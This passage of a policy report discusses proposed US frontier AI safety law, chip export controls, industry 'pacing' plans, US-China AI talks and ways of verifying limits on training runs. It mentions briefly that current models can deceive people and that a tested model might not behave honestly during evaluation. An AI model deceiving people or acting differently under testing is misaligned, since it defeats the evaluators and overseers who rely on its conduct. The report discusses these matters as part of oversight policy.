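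Khan compares the tests to a tollbooth for start-ups that grow large, but is more worried about developers' influence over the measurements. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop tests for self-improving AI together with the developers, using figures the developers supply. Companies could then influence what counts as dangerous without any change to the law. CAISI will need the developers' expertise, so Khan recommends that it publish its methods, have independent experts check them and keep the final decision for itself.

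Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear a different kind of capture, in which the rules are too easy on the leading companies. They argue that nobody can yet reliably predict what a model might do, so testing could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. Exempting more small companies would help with Sacks's worry that rules will be too hard on the leaders' competitors, but it would not make the rules any stricter for the leaders.

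### Protection against political misuse

Officials who can stop dangerous models could also use that power to punish companies they dislike. The FRONTIER Act contains several protections against this. The Secretary must normally give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order. The developer can request a hearing, see the information the Secretary relied on and get a decision within 30 days. Congress receives a copy of every order within three days.

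However, judges could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length would have ended without ordinary court review. Anthropic's October draft avoids this by requiring a judge's approval first, but a judge who needed several days to understand the evidence might act too late.

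The act would also forbid anyone in the federal government, including the president, from using another law to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause might not prevent a repeat of June 2026. Lutnick justified his order by saying that foreign military intelligence services might use the models, and a future Secretary could argue that this reason is different from an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause also would not clearly prevent a supply chain designation like the Pentagon's, since that dispute was about contract terms.

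Officials could also undermine the system by licensing no verifiers. The duty to hire a verifier begins only after the government has licensed one with room for a client, and the act sets no deadline for that. An administration that opposed the law could write the required regulations and then reject every applicant as unsuitable.

De Mooy points to encryption export rules as a model for limiting officials' discretion. For decades, the government published the key lengths that required a licence but kept its assessment methods classified. An AI law could take the same approach, with published thresholds for computing power or hacking ability. A biased official could still judge two models differently, but a published threshold would make it harder to demand a review of only one of them.

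### Can one agency promote an industry and regulate it?

The history of two older industries suggests that combining these jobs is risky. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to make it safe. Critics came to believe the commission played down dangers that might slow the industry. Congress abolished it in 1974, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and most of the research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

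The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have repeated the original arrangement almost exactly. Hawley and Blumenthal's choice of the Energy Department is also awkward, because the department inherited the promotional side of the old commission and wants powerful AI for its own research, though its secure laboratories and deep knowledge of nuclear weapons would be useful for testing. The FRONTIER Act would give the final decision to the Commerce Secretary, whose department exists largely to help American business. The Secretary would have to consult the under secretary for AI security but could overrule that official.

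After the split, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had good reason to refuse a risky reactor but little reason to approve a safe one quickly. Its critics blame it for making nuclear plants slow and expensive to build, though high construction costs and cheap natural gas also hurt the industry. In 2024 Congress told the commission to update its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. An AI regulator with the same habits could do more damage to a country's position, because leads in AI are short.

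The Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's preferred model, also once had to both promote aviation and regulate its safety. Congress largely removed the duty to promote in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. The agency still relied on Boeing's employees to do much of its certification work, and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Removing promotion from an agency's mission therefore doesn't make it independent if only the company understands the product, a problem CAISI would face from the start.

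These histories support giving an AI regulator a single mission of safety, its own experts, and firm deadlines for decisions. The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks could also help, because it gives a safety official a reason to allow a useful model without making them responsible for the industry's success. This would work better if the law specified which benefits count.

Aviation is an encouraging precedent because it became a huge American industry despite strict rules. But Semafor points out that flying took decades to become safe, as regulators and engineers learned from what went wrong. Aviation authorities could also ground a faulty aircraft after the first crash. Amodei accepts that the comparison with aviation may not last, and that the most powerful systems could come to resemble nuclear materials that can be made into weapons. In that case a regulator could not wait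 for accidents to learn from, and a rule that lets a model launch because the testers ran out of time would be much harder to defend.

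## Can rivals be brought to bear the same costs?

A federal safety law would bind Chinese developers only when they sell models in the United States. The United States could reduce the remaining difference in burden by restricting China's supply of chips to slow Chinese developers as well. American companies could agree to slow down together, which would at least keep them from falling behind each other. Or the United States and China could accept the same limits. Amodei's plan of September 2026 includes all of these measures, but so far only the chip controls have legal force.

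### Buying time with chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it also restricts exports of the machines that make them. Some supporters see the controls as a way to make AI development safer. In January 2026, Amodei argued that limiting chip sales to China would give democratic countries a "buffer" to build AI more carefully, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026).

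The Institute for Progress's rough estimates imply that halving Chinese companies' compute would add a little over three months to the American lead, or about half that if the companies made up the difference by copying. A 60- to 90-day hold on using new models for research would delay an American developer by 34 to 51 days a year, if each new model made research 40% faster. The extra lead would therefore offset one to three years of such holds. This gain would occur only once, so the United States would have to keep widening its advantage in chips to offset later holds.

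Chinese companies had got around the controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule against this, which took effect three days later. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies headquartered outside the United States now need a licence to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Because the rule covers shipments of hardware, it has a firmer legal basis than the June order against Anthropic, which treated the use of a model over the internet as an export.

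It is too early to measure the rule's effect. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to chips overseas. If that is right, rented chips matter a great deal to at least one leading Chinese developer. The controls' longer-term effect is harder to judge. The gap between American and Chinese models has not widened since 2023, but China might have caught up if there had been no controls. The United States has also never applied the controls consistently. It has allowed some sales of H200 chips, and Trump reportedly put off tougher limits before travelling to China in November, telling reporters that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there".

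Critics argue that the controls encourage China to replace American chips sooner. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier, and those sales fund the development of better chips. Trump has suggested a compromise, selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. That would keep Chinese developers a generation or so behind and weaken the market for domestic chips, but it would also give those developers far more compute than they have now.

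China can also retaliate. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. After the new rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

The controls also affect countries outside the contest. In The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Sinha points out that every measure in Amodei's plan for slowing China would slow India too.

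### Slowing down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, in case AI began to automate its own development too quickly. It did not call for an immediate slowdown.

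OpenAI backed the letter as a company, saying in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the world might at some point need to pace AI's progress. Altman had been shaken by the Hugging Face breach a few days earlier. He said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

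In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into a plan. He says he saw little point in a pause in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these behaviors. He thinks that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

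The plan begins by placing outside evaluators inside each frontier company. They would have desks, badges, laptops and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, and they would examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Without them, nobody outside a company could tell whether it was keeping a promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Altman soon said OpenAI would let independent evaluators in too.

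Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sinha objects that a bank examiner works for the regulator, whereas Anthropic invites its evaluators and keeps a narrow right to redact what they publish. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be lenient. But an evaluator who works inside the company will probably notice more than one who sees a model for 30 days before its launch.

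The next step in the plan is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law, even if their motive is safety, so Amodei wants the government's help. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might already protect them, though nobody has tested whether it could cover a slowdown.

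Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the plan within two days. None of them proposed a particular rate, and Sinha gives a reason to doubt the strength of their support. He writes that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI persuaded Trump to drop a proposed industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the three leading labs. Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, praised Amodei's plan a few weeks later. Each company gains if the others slow down, and praising the plan commits a company to little until somebody proposes a specific limit.

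On 29 September the White House produced a weaker version. Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Amodei and Musk signed a one-page voluntary accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It does not limit the pace of development, but it includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

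Coordination of this kind doesn't impose any of the costs on Chinese developers. Adding other democracies would also cover few more frontier developers, since the leading ones are all American. Those countries matter more for hardware. The Netherlands and Japan make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, and Taiwan makes most of the best chips, so China could evade American export controls much more easily without their help.

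### The Institute for Progress's doubts

The Institute for Progress examined three claims behind the employees' letter: that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. It found real evidence only for the first. The length of software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every seven months. On an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in roughly the time two human researchers took to improve it by 23%.

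Forecasts still differ by years. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while a simple METR model predicts 99% automation in 2032. In August, Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration in overall capabilities. In November, after the Institute had written its report, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which weakens the doubt that progress is accelerating.

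The Institute's main complaint is that "pacing" could mean almost anything, and it proposes a conditional version. The government would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips into safety research or into spreading existing AI through the economy. Overall progress might still be much faster than today, and a company that never crossed a threshold would lose nothing.

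This would reduce the harm to competitiveness, but it depends on someone being able to measure the danger. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in ChinaTalk's *Pacing the Frontier* that nobody can measure the frontier. The Institute proposes raising CAISI's budget to at least $84 million a year, partly so that the government could try to measure it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

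In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. Bessent said at the time that the two countries would draw up a "protocol", above all to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

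China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their regular trade talks (commerce ministry account in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Before the session, Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two sides to discuss slowing AI development. Later in September, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

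Trump ruled out anything more ambitious, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year and perhaps two (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Nearly every published estimate of the gap between the two countries' models is shorter than that.

In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be useful even though neither country requires its own developers to run such tests for catastrophic risks. But two days before the leaders met again, officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due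 in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent saying AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The agreement goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how the other could check compliance.

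None of this makes Chinese developers bear the burden of an American safety rule. However, former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said the talks give Washington a valuable view of China's progress and weaknesses. Better information could calm a race if China is further behind than Americans fear, or intensify it if China is closer.

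### How Beijing received Amodei's plan

Chinese state media treated the September plan as an attack. The Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The reaction is understandable because Amodei asks China to help slow AI down while asking Washington to tighten chip controls, stop smuggling and prevent distillation.

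Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser, objects to Amodei's language as well as his policies. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, he argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He would start with dangers that both countries recognise. But Amodei has to persuade Americans who think any deal would favour China, and softer language might lose him their support.

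Xi himself has been less hostile to the general aim. In Shenzhen he called for China and the United States to work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He spoke in general terms, and China has not offered to slow its own developers.

An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic had earlier discussed a pause only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had done so. Such a pause would need both the US and Chinese governments, which gives China some influence over whether it happens.

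### Amodei's ladder

Amodei suggests starting with narrow agreements and adding stricter ones if they work. The Indian Express and Sinha describe four levels, which differ greatly in what each side would have to check.

| Agreement | What each side would have to establish | Can it be checked today? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI help with biological weapons | The other side's models refuse such requests, even when users try to get around the refusal | Yes for public models, no for secret ones |
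| Testing before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks | The tests took place, and the model on sale is the one that passed | Partly, if developers give testers access |
| "Speed limit" on AI that improves itself | How quickly the other side's unreleased models are improving | No, because there is no agreed measure |
| Full pause | No large training run is under way anywhere, including at hidden sites | No, because it would require tracking nearly every advanced chip |

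A ban on AI models helping people make biological weapons is the easiest rule for rivals to agree on, because both governments fear terrorists who might make such weapons. Each government can test the other's public models by asking them dangerous questions, without entering a data centre. A cheating government could still train a secret model for its own weapons programme, but it would gain little by also giving the public a model that helps make these weapons.

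Before a model is released, inspectors could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights they tested and later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, so a match would prove that the model was the same. It would not prove that the tests were good or that the model had behaved honestly during them.

A limit on the speed of AI development would be much harder to enforce. If the two countries limited an input, such as the compute that companies use for research, a company could still move faster by using its allowance more efficiently. Amodei accepts that limits on inputs may be "gameable". A company could also evade a limit on results by keeping its best model secret.

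In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If one side stopped and the other secretly continued, the honest side could lose its entire lead before it noticed.

### Why missiles are easier to count than training runs

Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. Their 1972 agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Each side could count the other's silos in satellite photographs, and both promised not to hide them.

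The 1963 treaty against nuclear testing was also limited to what instruments could detect. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which produce fallout, flashes or sound waves that other countries can detect from far away. It left out underground tests because seismometers could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. Monitoring had improved greatly by 1996, when negotiators finished a treaty against all nuclear tests. Governments can therefore make more activities verifiable by investing in monitoring.

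A large data centre is at least as visible as a missile silo, but the work inside it isn't. Sinha points out that a centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering questions about recipes. Both kinds of work use the same chips, and they are becoming more alike, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers.

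A cheater willing to wait longer could also use a smaller site. Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in 2022, can do about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in most American proposals, would take 100,000 H100s about 29 days and 10,000 H100s about nine and a half months. The smaller cluster would need roughly 14 megawatts, no more than a large factory might use. Newer chips would need less time or a smaller building.

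### Ways to check

Researchers have proposed several methods, and they would work best in combination:

- Satellites and intelligence agencies can look for large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. They can find most big data centres, but not what runs in them.
- A registry can follow each advanced chip from the factory onwards. To confirm where a chip is, a trusted server sends it a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is within 150 kilometres.
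- Chips can keep records. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that they occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors its data and settings, and the inspectors would rerun a small part of the training to see whether it led from one snapshot to the next. A secret run would leave snapshots that the developer could not explain.
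- Inspectors, embedded evaluators and whistleblowers can report what instruments miss.

Most of the technical methods are not ready for use between rivals. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI and industry to build prototypes, test them on real hardware and construct one data centre that outsiders could fully verify. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign compute without the other side's permission, as satellites monitored missiles.

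Close checking can expose secrets, because inspectors who rerun part of a training run might learn how the developer trains its models, which a rival would like to steal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explicitly accepts this risk. It also accepts that the agreement would give up America's lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, on the grounds that racing to superintelligence would be worse. Someone who considers a catastrophe unlikely would find these sacrifices far too great.

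Dossier's opinion piece *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that an agreement with China to slow AI would be "unverifiable by its nature" and would in practice slow only the United States. It cites the Paris climate agreement as a warning because the United States promised early cuts in emissions while China's could keep rising until about 2030. The objection is sound for an agreement signed today to limit the pace of AI development. It does not hold for the lower levels of Amodei's ladder, and the history of nuclear testing suggests that it may not always hold for the higher ones.

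### Do chip controls make an agreement less likely?

Export controls on chips may make it harder to persuade China to accept the same costs. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggested in May that keeping chips out of the AI talks might create a better atmosphere, but the first session was part of the trade negotiations. Chinese officials who see the controls as an effort to keep their country weak will probably see a proposed slowdown the same way.

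The controls could also make verification harder. Today most of the world's advanced AI chips come from a few American designers and Taiwanese factories, so a registry could cover nearly all of them. If the controls push China to make its own, those chips will be outside any registry run by the United States or its allies. China would have to agree to track them itself, and the United States would have to trust its count.

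The opposite view is that China has little reason to negotiate unless it is clearly behind. Amodei expects that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to agree on limits. Fist and colleagues likewise think a longer lead would give the United States more leverage. The events of November offer some support. Trump and Xi reached their agreement on military AI three days after Washington announced the new chip rule, and China still promised more cooperation on AI. But that agreement required little of either side, so it provides little evidence about whether China would accept a limit on training while the controls remain.

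Timing is the bigger difficulty for Amodei. Three to five years from September 2026 is 2029 to 2031, but leaders at his own company and OpenAI expect to automate AI research by 2028. If they are right, the most dangerous period could arrive before the lead has produced any agreement.

The United States could instead offer China chips in exchange for monitoring. It might sell a limited number that report their location and keep records of training, which would help Chinese developers and let the United States monitor more of their compute. Trump's suggestion about Blackwell chips could have started such a bargain, but the only condition he mentioned was that the chips no longer be the most advanced.
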